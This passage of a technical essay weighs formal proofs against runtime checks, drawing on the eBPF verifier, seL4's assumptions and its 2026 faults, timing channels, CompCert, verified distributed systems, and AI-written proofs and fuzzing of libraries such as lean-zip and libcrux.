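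They also found six operations that could compute a range too narrow to include the true result. No actual eBPF program could trigger these faults, because a shared routine adjusted the ranges after every operation, so the operations never received the inputs that would cause a fault. The routine masked the faults much as the Therac-20's circuits had masked faults in its software, and changing the routine could have exposed them. Kernel developers accepted corrections to all six operations.

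Even a perfect verifier would leave eBPF with security problems. The verifier checks that a program calls the kernel's helper functions with suitable arguments, but not that the functions themselves are correct, as Sisto (2025) notes in a lecture. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gathered vulnerabilities from kernel fixes, automated test reports and public databases. The largest share arose while accepted programs were running and interacting with the rest of the kernel, and fewer came from the verifier and the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code.

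### The runtime limits that Linux added

In 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's security research team, used eBPF to demonstrate a flaw in processors. Modern processors predict which way a branch in a program will go and start executing that path before the branch is resolved. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but traces remain in the processor's cache, and an attacker can sometimes use them to work out secret data. A program with a correct length check could therefore briefly read out of bounds while the processor followed a wrongly predicted path. The verifier's analysis of what programs compute was correct, but its model of the machine left out this prediction.

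An early fix proved insufficient. Borkmann (2019), in *bpf: prevent out of bounds speculation on pointer arithmetic*, then added a runtime check that an accepted program did not previously contain. When a program without special privileges adds a variable offset x to a memory address, the verifier works out the largest offset that is still safe. If the address is already at least 8 bytes into a 48-byte area, for example, the limit is 40. The verifier then inserts a few instructions that compute:

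x stays x if 0 ≤ x ≤ limit, and becomes 0 otherwise.

These instructions use arithmetic instead of a branch, so they do not depend on another guess. In normal execution they change nothing, because the verifier has already proved that x is within the limit. On a wrongly guessed path, they can prevent an access that the original proof did not cover. Replacing x with 0 can also cause errors in later steps, so the verifier simulates that case too and rejects the program if it would access memory out of bounds.

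The new check was also faulty. Tenable's *CVE-2021-33200* records that kernels up to version 5.12.7 enforced incorrect limits, which attackers could exploit to read and write kernel memory. The verifier calculates these limits from its own record of possible values, so the check is much less independent than the Therac-25's added shut-off circuit.

Linux then restricted who could load programs. Only two of the 32 program types had ever been open to users without administrator rights, and by Starovoitov's account hardly anyone used them that way. In May 2021, a patch archived by Openwall (2021) offered a setting that turned this access off but let administrators restore it. That October, *bpf: Disallow unprivileged bpf by default* (Gupta, 2021) made "off" the default, citing attacks that exploit speculative execution in the processor. Ubuntu's notice, *Disable unprivileged BPF by default*,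 gives a broader reason, citing the many security issues found over the years even though the programs were "restricted and verified".

This permission test is also a runtime check, but it runs when a user loads a program rather than at every memory access. It lowers the demands on the verifier, which now mostly handles programs from people who already have considerable power over the machine. Starovoitov thinks a verifier bug that lets such a person crash the kernel should not count as a security hole, and complains that each such bug still gets an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. A reader of Edge's article objected that the verifier either is a security boundary or isn't. The answer matters because a tool that only has to catch honest mistakes needs far weaker evidence than one that has to stop an attacker.

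### Proving the verifier

If the verifier's decisions replace runtime checks, the obvious next step is to prove the verifier correct. Sisto noted in October 2025 that it had no formal soundness proof. The verifier as a whole still has none, but researchers have proved important parts. Shachnai and colleagues built a tool, Agni, that translates the verifier's C code into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether each operation's predicted range always contains the true result. Changes to the kernel increased Agni's running time from hours to weeks, until the researchers split each proof into smaller ones. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes a new method for tracking bits through a multiplication and formalizes it in Rocq, a proof checker. Linux has included the method since version 6.18.

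By 2026, Agni had proved that the verifier's arithmetic and branching operations were sound in kernel versions up to 7.1-rc1. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a fault that these proofs missed and that had affected the kernel for more than three years. Suppose the verifier's information about a value's bits shows that it is exactly 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. The test can never succeed, but an older version of the verifier checked only the value's range, so it explored the impossible path. Combining the two facts then produced a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier discarded all its information about the value and continued, so it could reject a safe program because of code that would never run.

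The proofs had not covered this because their theorem says only that if a real value takes a path, the verifier's range contains it. No real value takes an impossible path, so the theorem is true there whatever the verifier does. This did not let unsafe programs through, but in one incident the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, which manages networking for groups of servers, after a reboot, and an entire cluster lost connectivity. Vishwanathan and colleagues designed a test that recognises impossible paths and lets the verifier skip them. It adds 1.48 per cent to the verifier's work on average, and the kernel has adopted its central routine.

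Other researchers have tried to get the verifier to accept safe programs that it wrongly rejects, such as the one with the 800-byte buffer. With the eBPF Certificate Framework, an add-on to the kernel, the user's computer runs the search for a proof outside the kernel, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel checks the proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this checker. It accepted some proof steps without examining them, and one of its rules was correct for ordinary integers but not for fixed-size numbers, which wrap round when they get too large. They showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

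Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, handles memory safely and finishes in time proportional to its input size. Connecting the C code to its specification took more than 52,000 lines of proof, and the time and memory bounds took nearly 13,000 more. Even so, Keel counts its steps and memory use while it runs, and stops if either exceeds a budget. These counters made the proof easier because Cai and colleagues didn't have to prove that the checker's internal tables never become slow to search. If a table does become slow, Keel uses up its budget and stops.

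*Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Gerhorst, 2025) proposes a different safeguard, verifying each program twice with tools that are as unlike each other as possible. An unsafe program would then pass only if both tools missed the problem, and the second check would not slow the running program. A second copy of the same verifier would add nothing, as with Le Lann's point about Ariane's spare unit.

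### The price of keeping a check

Runtime checks can add very little overhead. Borkmann tested the new limits by applying them to every program, including privileged ones that normally don't need them. A network load balancer stayed at 1,738 instructions, and the most complex program in a current Cilium file stayed at 3,817. One from an older file grew from 2,576 to 2,582, or about 0.2 per cent. These figures measure size, not speed, and the increases are small partly because compilers mostly use fixed offsets, which need no runtime limit. Cai and colleagues timed a different kind of check, Keel's counters, and found that removing them made the ten largest proofs 2 per cent faster to check.

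A team that wants to remove a check because it is slow should first see whether a faster version would do. Processor makers had asked Linux to block the processor's wrong guesses with instructions that make it wait, which Starovoitov recalled would have had a huge effect on performance. The kernel developers instead steered the guesses towards safe addresses. If a check slows the system by only a fraction of a per cent, removing it gains little, however good the proof is.

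### Friendly and hostile inputs

| | SPARK | eBPF |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the program | Developers who want it to be correct | Anyone allowed to load it, possibly an attacker |
| When the tool checks it | During development, for up to a few hours | In the running kernel, whenever someone loads it |
| What has to work | GNATprove, its solvers and the compiler | The verifier, its compiler and the helper functions |
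| What one wrong acceptance can cost | A fault in that program | Control of the whole machine |

In both cases, more checking code leaves more room for faults. But a fault in GNATprove does harm only if a developer happens to write code that triggers it and the program then receives an input that exposes it. Suppose a fault affects only one of the 2⁶⁴ values a 64-bit register can hold. A program that received a million random values a second would take about 585,000 years on average to hit that value, but an attacker who finds it by reading the source code can use it on the first attempt.

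Real inputs are rarely random, even without an attacker. On its first flight, Ariane 5 reached a value its software could not handle. A trustworthy developer's program can also receive untrustworthy data. If a SPARK program reads messages from the internet, strangers choose its inputs, so a mistaken justification or an unproved caller in that program should be taken as seriously as a fault in the eBPF verifier.

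## The seL4 kernel: security faults outside the proof

The eBPF verifier checks only the small programs that users load into Linux, and nobody has proved Linux itself correct. seL4 is a much smaller kernel with a machine-checked proof of nearly all its code. In July 2026 its maintainers fixed two security faults in versions that the proof covers. Both were in functions that the proof assumes to be correct, so neither contradicted the proof.

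### A kernel small enough to prove

An ordinary operating system runs most of its services inside the kernel, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes a *microkernel*, a different design that keeps only the essentials in the privileged kernel, such as dividing memory between programs, sharing out processor time and passing messages. Device drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs, so seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code.

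Size matters because proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length. The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. If this relationship held at larger scales, a kernel with a specification a thousand times as long would take 11 million person-years to verify.

That first proof established *functional correctness*. A specification written in formal logic describes how the kernel responds to every request and interrupt, and the theorem connects it to the C code:

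if the assumptions hold, the C code does only what the specification allows.

The specification never allows the kernel to read past the end of an array, so the code cannot do so either. The team worked in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which the word "sorry" marks a statement not yet fully proved. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, reports in *seL4 News* that the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

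Code can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is flawed, so researchers also proved that seL4's specification enforces security. Because the C code does only what the specification allows, these results also apply to the code. On some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled machine code matches the C, so users do not have to trust the compiler. The proofs now total well over a million lines.

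### What isolation means

Suppose the pump's control program shares a processor with a program that shows the tank's level on a web page. Anyone on the internet can send data to the web program, and nobody has proved anything about it. On seL4, a program can reach an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a *capability* for that object. A capability is a token that names the object and its permitted uses. Attackers who take over the web program get only the capabilities it holds.

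The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* divides isolation into integrity, availability and confidentiality. For the pump, integrity means the web program cannot change the controller's data without authorisation. Availability means it cannot interfere with the controller's access to resources, and confidentiality means it cannot learn the controller's data.

The guarantees depend on how engineers configure the system. If they gave the web program write access to the pump's settings, attackers could flood the tank without violating any theorem. Confidentiality also holds only between *domains*, groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. Until 2026, the proof required a single schedule that was compiled into the kernel and couldn't change while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, then built and verified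 a version that can load different schedules, so a system can now have long turns while it starts up and short ones afterwards.

The proofs cover only a single processor core and only certain combinations of processor and build settings, which the foundation calls *verified configurations*. The number of these is growing quickly. In March 2026 Heiser expected a proof in 2027 for the version of seL4 that caps each program's processor time. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for that version on RISC-V processors in June, and the confidentiality proof for the standard version on 64-bit Arm in August. But the time-capping version still had no finished proof on Arm. A team that relies on "the seL4 proof" has to check whether its processor and settings have a proof of the property it needs.

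seL4 is in effect a runtime monitor for the programs above it. While the system runs, it examines each request and refuses those that lack a capability. The proof is about this monitor, and it is the reason engineers can leave the web program unproved.

### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the kernel's users have to take on trust:

| Assumption | Extent | What the proof leaves out |
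|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, similar on other processors | Entering and leaving the kernel, direct access to hardware |
| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines | Everything before the kernel reaches its starting state |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Functions in the assembly layer | Any effect of these functions on the kernel |
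| Devices do not overwrite memory | Every device that can write to memory directly | Mistakes in those devices and their drivers |
| The hardware works as modelled | The whole processor | Faults, tampering, use outside its operating conditions |
| The hardware model includes every way to pass information (confidentiality only) | Known to be false | Timing |

seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of verified code and about 1,540 lines of unverified assembly and boot code, so about one line in eight has no proof, even in a verified configuration.

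Caches hold copies of recently used memory, and the processor's translation lookaside buffer holds recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. The kernel has to clear or update both at the right moments, or a program might keep using memory that the kernel has already taken away. The proof assumes these operations have no effect on the kernel's own behaviour, which is true as long as the kernel uses them correctly.

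The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, even though the kernel's own memory accesses pass through address translation. To justify this assumption, the proof team worked out which conditions the kernel must meet and proved that it meets them. This part of the proof is weaker than the rest because Isabelle cannot check whether the list of conditions is complete. The seL4 Foundation tells readers that they have to trust its team on this point.

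Devices such as network cards can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel, so the foundation requires a proof of every driver for these devices. Heiser describes another option, which is to run an unproved driver inside a virtual machine and use an IOMMU to limit which parts of memory the device can reach. The IOMMU is hardware that acts as a runtime monitor in place of the missing proof.

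The seL4 Foundation argues that the proof's assumptions are not limitations, because reviewers can examine a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code. Such a list would have helped Ariane's reviewers. But someone still has to check each assumption against the real machine, and checking some of them took many years.

### The faults of July 2026

Version 16.0.0 came out on 22 July 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes the version's focus as validating assumptions and improving checks in unverified code, and lists three security faults.

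The most instructive security fault could crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm processors. A program can have the kernel carry out cache maintenance on a page of memory. If the program had earlier removed the page table that mapped that page, it could be left with a stale capability, which still referred to the page although the page was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this before starting the maintenance, so the processor raised an exception in kernel code and the system crashed. Every earlier version had the problem, including verified configurations that did not use the processor's virtualisation features.

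Heiser had written in March that the verification rules out kernel crashes. The theorem rules them out in a model where cache maintenance has no effect on the kernel, but on the real processor cache maintenance could crash it. *seL4 Proofs* says that the code assumed to be correct, including the caching code, has a fairly high density of tests, but those tests had evidently not exposed the missing check.

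A program could trigger the crash only if it had the authority to map and unmap memory, which any program with a capability for raw, unallocated memory could obtain. Microkit and CAmkES, two toolkits for building systems on seL4, do not give their components the necessary capabilities. So the pump's web program could not have crashed a system built with either toolkit, even though the kernel had the fault. Systems that allocate memory freely while running were more exposed.

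The other fault in verified configurations affected Arm processors running virtual machines. When the kernel switches threads, it has to save the contents of the registers and restore them later. It did not do this properly for a register called PAR_EL1, so a thread that wrote to the register at the right moment could change the value another thread was about to read. Only threads at the privilege level of a guest operating system could be affected, not ordinary programs. The foundation rated this fault as medium and the crash as critical.

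This was a small breach of integrity, the property that Proofcraft had proved for 64-bit Arm in 2025. The confidentiality proof that followed in August 2026 would presumably not have revealed the fault either, because both proofs assume that switching is correct.

The remaining fault was the most dangerous, since it let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the kernel. It affected virtual machines on 64-bit x86 processors, and only in configurations that have no proof. The attacker needed control of both a guest system and the program that manages it. When the kernel failed to enter the guest, it could jump to an address the attacker chose.

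Earlier releases had followed a similar pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) both fixed crashes that programs could cause, and both crashes were in unverified virtualisation code:

| Fixed in | Effect | In a verified configuration? | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Crash when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor | No | Virtualisation on several Arm cores |
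| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Crash after errors in the records of virtual processors | No | Virtualisation on x86 |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Crash during cache maintenance | Yes | Assumed cache functions |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | One thread changes another's register | Yes | Assumed switching code |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Attacker runs code in the kernel | No | Virtualisation on x86 |

Attempts to extend the proofs have also exposed faults, so starting a proof is a good way to find bugs in code that doesn't have one yet. While proving integrity for virtual machines on 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual processor's timer registers. Alison Felizzi found the same fault independently. Work on the time-capping version uncovered some of the problems fixed in release 16.0.0.

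Version 17.0.0 was released after the August proof. The maintainers had audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover, and fixed problems in unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues, and recommended that users upgrade because some of the changes affect security. It said the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel for which the proofs make no guarantees.

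The audit is a sensible way to use a proof, because reviewers can mostly leave the 10,000 proved lines alone and spend their time on the remaining code. But attackers can also read the proof's list of assumptions, and AI has made it easier for them, too, to search the unproved parts.

### Timing channels

The foundation knows that one assumption in the table is false. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every way information can pass between programs, but the model leaves out time.

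Suppose program A holds a secret bit and is written to send it to program B, although the kernel gives them no way to communicate. They take turns on the same processor. To send a 1, A reads a large amount of its own memory, which pushes B's data out of the cache. To send a 0, A does nothing. On its next turn, B times how long it takes to read its own memory. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so there is no forbidden access for the kernel to block.

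A *timing channel* is a path of this kind, along which information travels through how long something takes. The confidentiality theorem compares possible runs of the system. Simplified, it is:

if two runs differ only in A's secret, B observes the same thing in both.

In the model, B observes only the contents of the memory and registers it can access. Those contents can be identical in both runs while B's reads take longer in one of them. The timing difference then leaks the secret even though the theorem holds, because the model does not represent time.

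*Time protection* is a set of measures to close these channels. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison's abstract for a workshop in July 2026, explains that the kernel must either divide a piece of hardware between A and B or reset it before B's turn. The kernel can divide the large caches outside the processor core by giving each program memory that uses a different region of the cache. The small caches inside the core cannot be divided this way, so the kernel must flush them at every switch.

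Flushing can reveal something about A's activity, because it may take longer when A has been busy. The kernel therefore also waits so that every switch takes the same time. For example, if a switch takes between 20 and 50 microseconds depending on what A did, the kernel always starts B after 50 microseconds, so B learns nothing from when its turn begins. The kernel flushes and waits at every switch, whether or not A is trying to send a message, so this protection, unlike a runtime monitor, does not have to detect anything.

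Many processors cannot do all this. Sison cites tests by Qian Ge on x86 and two Arm platforms, all of which lacked instructions to flush many of the small structures inside the core. Some of these structures could not be switched off either, which left channels that no kernel could close. A software workaround fills the caches with known data instead of flushing them, but proving that it works would require an exact model of how the cache chooses what to discard. For that, manufacturers would have to disclose internal details of their designs.

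Sison's group at the University of New South Wales has worked with ETH Zürich on a RISC-V design that supplies the missing features. One instruction flushes everything inside the core and waits until a set time, and the outer cache has partitions of adjustable size that the kernel can flush individually. In July 2026 the group was still adding time protection to seL4's existing proofs. The finished theorem will apply only to hardware that provides these operations.

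Until then, the confidentiality proof does not justify dropping other defences against timing leaks when secret and untrusted work share an ordinary processor. Moving the secret work to a separate computer is cruder, but it does not depend on which caches the kernel can flush.

### The manual and the specification

Sison also describes a gap at the upper end of the proof, between the kernel and the programs that use it. Programmers learn what a system call does from seL4's reference manual, which is in English. The C code matches the formal specification, but nobody had proved that the specification provides everything the manual describes.

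This became a practical problem when researchers verified the main message loop of Microkit. Both their proof and the kernel's were valid, but theirs assumes that system calls behave in ways the kernel's proof had never established.

Calls that wait for another program are the difficult cases to verify. A program that calls Recv may sleep until a different program sends a signal, and the kernel can handle any number of unrelated events in between. The proof must show that none of those events disturbs anything the sleeping program relies on. Sison reported that proofs for a few such cases were almost complete, with more system calls to follow.

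For the same reason, the foundation still tests code that it has proved. The tests show whether the kernel does what its developers intended, which may differ from what they specified. The foundation runs hundreds of tests for every change to the code, and these also cover the assumed and unverified parts.

### Attackers and years of use

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional attackers test seL4 as part of its HACMS programme. Engineers had rebuilt the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, so that seL4 separated the critical functions from a virtual machine running Linux. The attackers started with full control inside that virtual machine, which made this a fairly direct test of isolation. They failed to break out of the virtual machine or disrupt the flight.

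DARPA repeated the challenge publicly at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, inviting visitors to "steal this drone". According to Heiser, nobody compromised the seL4-based system. Both exercises tested particular systems for a limited period, and someone trying to take over an aircraft has little use for a timing channel that leaks a secret a few bits at a time.

Years of use provide broader evidence. Heiser says seL4 runs in national security systems, NIO electric cars and an aircraft radio system. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. Ordinary code of the same length, about 10,000 lines, would contain 10 to 30 bugs by the rule of thumb Heiser cites, which is 1 to 3 per 1,000 lines.

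The kernel's unproved code makes the comparison more convincing, because the same developers wrote it to similar standards and users ran it on the same machines. The foundation has found defects in every class of this code, including the boot code and the hardware assumptions, so care and experience alone would not explain why the verified part has none.

A comparison with Linux is more striking than seL4's record since 2009, but the record is better evidence for the proof because it counts every kind of functional defect. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run, which cost $1.2 million, the company's AI found and validated 948 flaws that let a user gain greater control of a Linux machine. Linux has around 40 million lines of code. At that rate, a portion as long as seL4's verified code would contain about a quarter of a flaw on average, so finding none in seL4 would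 be unremarkable.

### Checks the proof replaced and checks it left

seL4's verified kernel code does not need runtime checks for out-of-range array indexes, invalid pointers or arithmetic overflow, because the proof covers every request a program could make, including hostile ones. Without such a proof, C programmers have to write these checks by hand or accept the risk, since C, unlike Ada, does not insert them automatically.

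The kernel still has to check each request by looking up the caller's capability. The specification requires this lookup, and the proof shows that the kernel does it correctly. The processor's memory management unit also keeps checking every memory access that a program makes. Removing either check would remove the isolation that the proof is about.

The maintainers have been adding checks where the kernel meets its environment. The kernel now has to make sure that a page is still mapped before it performs cache maintenance. Version 16.0.0 added further checks on the memory regions that the kernel receives at start-up on Arm and RISC-V. On x86, the kernel validates the size of entries in a table from the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. If a write to the wrong device register could halt the machine, the seL4 Foundation asks for either a verified driver or a verified component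 that inspects each write first.

Most of these checks should add very little overhead. The start-up checks run once per boot, and the cache check runs only when a program invokes cache maintenance.

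## Verified compilers and libraries: where testers still found bugs

Both faults that seL4's maintainers fixed in verified configurations were in functions that the proof assumes to be correct. One kernel is not enough evidence to tell whether that is typical, but outsiders have also tested verified compilers, databases and libraries, some with millions of automated runs. The bugs they found could be in the proved code, its specification, the unproved code around it or the tools. A team that knows where the bugs usually are can better judge which tests and runtime checks it can drop.

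### CompCert and the random programs

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, the verified C compiler, as one of the first major successes of large-scale verification. CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

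Testing a compiler with random programs is hard because nobody knows in advance what a random program should print. The tool Csmith generates random C programs that take no input and end by printing a checksum of their variables, which gives testers an output to compare. They compile each program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels, and run every version. If four versions print one number and the fifth prints another, the fifth was probably miscompiled.

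The comparison is fair only if the C language defines the program's meaning, so Csmith avoids undefined behaviour. For example, it wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that check the operands first. CompCert's theorem also applies only to programs without undefined behaviour, so the test programs were within its scope.

Over three years, Csmith exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler in the study, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which reads and simplifies the C source and had no proof at the time. In its proved optimisation passes, the testers found none of the errors they kept finding in the same part of other compilers.

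CompCert also had a bug in the code it passes to the assembler, a separate program that produces the final machine code. To reserve 44,432 bytes of memory on a PowerPC processor, CompCert put the number −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which holds nothing below −32,768. The proof did not rule this out because its model of the processor set no limit on the number. CompCert's developers had relied on the assembler to reject numbers that did not fit. A number too large for 16 bits led to the loss of Ariane 5, but here the assembler's unproved check caught the error, and the only harm was that the program would not build.

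By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could not find a wrong translation, after about six years of processor time. In later versions, the proof covered more of the front end. The result is good evidence for putting less effort into testing CompCert's optimiser, but it does not justify removing the assembler's range check, which compensated for a gap in the proof.

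### Three databases and the code around them

A distributed system, in which several servers keep copies of the same data, interacts with its environment much more than a compiler, which reads and writes files. Networks lose messages, disks fill up and servers restart at bad moments. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reading and testing the code of three distributed systems with proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

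Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved code to the operating system. For instance, when a Verdi server restarted, this layer tried to load a saved snapshot of the server's data. If it failed to open the file for any reason, it proceeded as if no snapshot existed, and the proved code then ran correctly from a starting state that lacked the saved data. None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers keep their copies of the data consistent. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and they were the main subject of the proofs.

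Other bugs were in the specifications and the tools. If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build system could report that verification had succeeded.

These were research prototypes, so a mature product would probably have fewer bugs in its connecting layer. The layer was small enough to test directly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, that focuses on the assumptions at this boundary and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

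### A compression library that AI agents proved

AI agents can now write a program and its proof together. Ten of them built lean-zip, an implementation of the widely used compression library zlib, in the programming language of the Lean proof checker. One of their main theorems is that compression loses nothing:

if the data is smaller than 1 gigabyte, then decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Slides that Lean's developers presented in June 2026 give a version of the theorem in which the caller chooses the size limit. Both versions cover only data that lean-zip compressed itself. An attacker who sends a malicious file will not have used lean-zip's compressor, so the theorem offers the victim no protection. The protection comes from the Lean language, which rules out most memory errors by construction.

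The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger gave Anthropic's Claude a copy of the code without its theorems or documentation, in case the model gave up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed a target many altered inputs and check for crashes, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known weaknesses of zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code. Without knowing about the proofs, Claude called the code one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed.

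It did find two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover. Both involve a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives an implausible size for its contents.

One is a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime library, which is part of the trusted computing base of every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it needs 24 for bookkeeping. The largest n that a 64-bit number can hold is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and the sum wraps round:

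24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, but the program then reads the file into that space as if the space could hold 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and five lines of code could reproduce it. Lean's developers had a fix under review when the post appeared.

The other bug is a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP headers. The agents had proved no theorems about this parser. When a header gives a size of several exabytes, the parser tries to reserve that much memory and the program crashes.

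The ordinary unzip program compares the claimed size with the file's actual size before reserving any memory. That runtime check would have stopped both of these files, including the one that exploits the runtime library. It belongs in the parser, where outside data enters, but a developer who hears that lean-zip is "verified end to end" might well think it unnecessary.

### From fuzz tests to proofs

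Lean-zip was new code, so its developers could write it with a proof in mind. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about code that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Developers who use it write small test programs, each of which passes an input to some function of their library. A fuzzer runs such a program on millions of inputs. Claude instead turned the test into a theorem about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each of 239 entry points is roughly:

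if the input is under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the Rocq proof checker verified the proofs, which total about 180 million lines. A typical test program has 18,000 machine instructions and needed 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. The whole effort took a few weeks.

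As with seL4, the attempts at proof also exposed faults. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof covers only the repaired version, and the old version still contains a known bug.

The theorem also falls short of showing that the library is safe. Only functions with a fuzz test have a theorem, and a function that returns the wrong answer without crashing, such as the pump function that always returns 0, still satisfies its theorem. The proofs model a single-threaded, statically linked program (one that contains its own copy of all the library code it uses) on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. They don't cover faults that involve several threads, separately loaded libraries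 or malfunctioning hardware.

Few users run the libraries in that setting. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whereas the proofs use a simpler library called musl. Most users therefore have strong evidence about a program closely related to the one they run. A memory error in shared C source would usually have shown up on RISC-V too, but one in x86-specific code would not.

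In Leip's own project, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 proved a property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. Before the program's first line runs, glibc runs a good deal of start-up code, including a function that compares two pieces of text. On the team's processor that function has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. glibc selects among several versions of the function according to the processor, so the proof holds only for the processor model in the team's development machine. If a company moved the same program file to a different server, glibc could select code that the proof doesn't cover. Checking the processor model once at start-up would catch this.

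Some of the 2026 proofs cover more than the absence of crashes. Anthropic and Theorem also had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python and prove that it follows a formal description of what Python programs mean. Nobody can prove that such a description matches the standard interpreter's behaviour in every case, so the developers compared the new interpreter with the standard one, much as Csmith compares compilers. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both. The results agreed for 99.95 per cent, and the roughly 850 disagreements all turned out to be known edge cases.

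*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more ambitious proof, produced by Google DeepMind's agents. It shows that the machine code of libsignal, the main software library of the Signal messaging app, provides properties such as forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Lean's kernel checks the proof's lines, about 6.5 million of them, so reviewers don't have to read them. They do have to read the specifications and processor model that the proof rests on, about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, because a mistake there could make the proof worthless.

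### The dispute over libcrux

Mistakes of that kind are central to a dispute over libcrux, an encryption library that the company Cryspen writes in Rust. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and its companion hpke-rs. In the June 2026 revision, nine are in unproved code and four are in specifications and proofs.

The nine resemble the bugs in the distributed systems. One caused real decryption failures in a new part of Signal's encryption, because libcrux's code for different processors did not order bytes consistently. Another came from a missing runtime check. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, a post by Kobeissi's audit firm, Symbolic Software, that refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, explains that hpke-rs numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter. The encryption depends on never using the same number twice, but the counter returns to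 zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would take about 50 days at 1,000 messages a second. With one common cipher, an eavesdropper can then forge messages. Rust normally checks for such overflows in debug builds but not in release builds, so the check was missing only from the version that users ran.

Cryspen replied on 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi published the first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that verification was never meant to guarantee a library without bugs. The guarantees apply only to the proved modules, which the code repository lists, and libcrux is still a pre-release. Bhargavan also gives figures for HACL*, an older library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its verified source produces 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of unproved C, little more than 1 per cent of the total,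 connect that code to the platform. In nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the connecting code.

Bhargavan added that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software then examined that code and reported three errors. The June revision of Kobeissi's paper includes a fourth.

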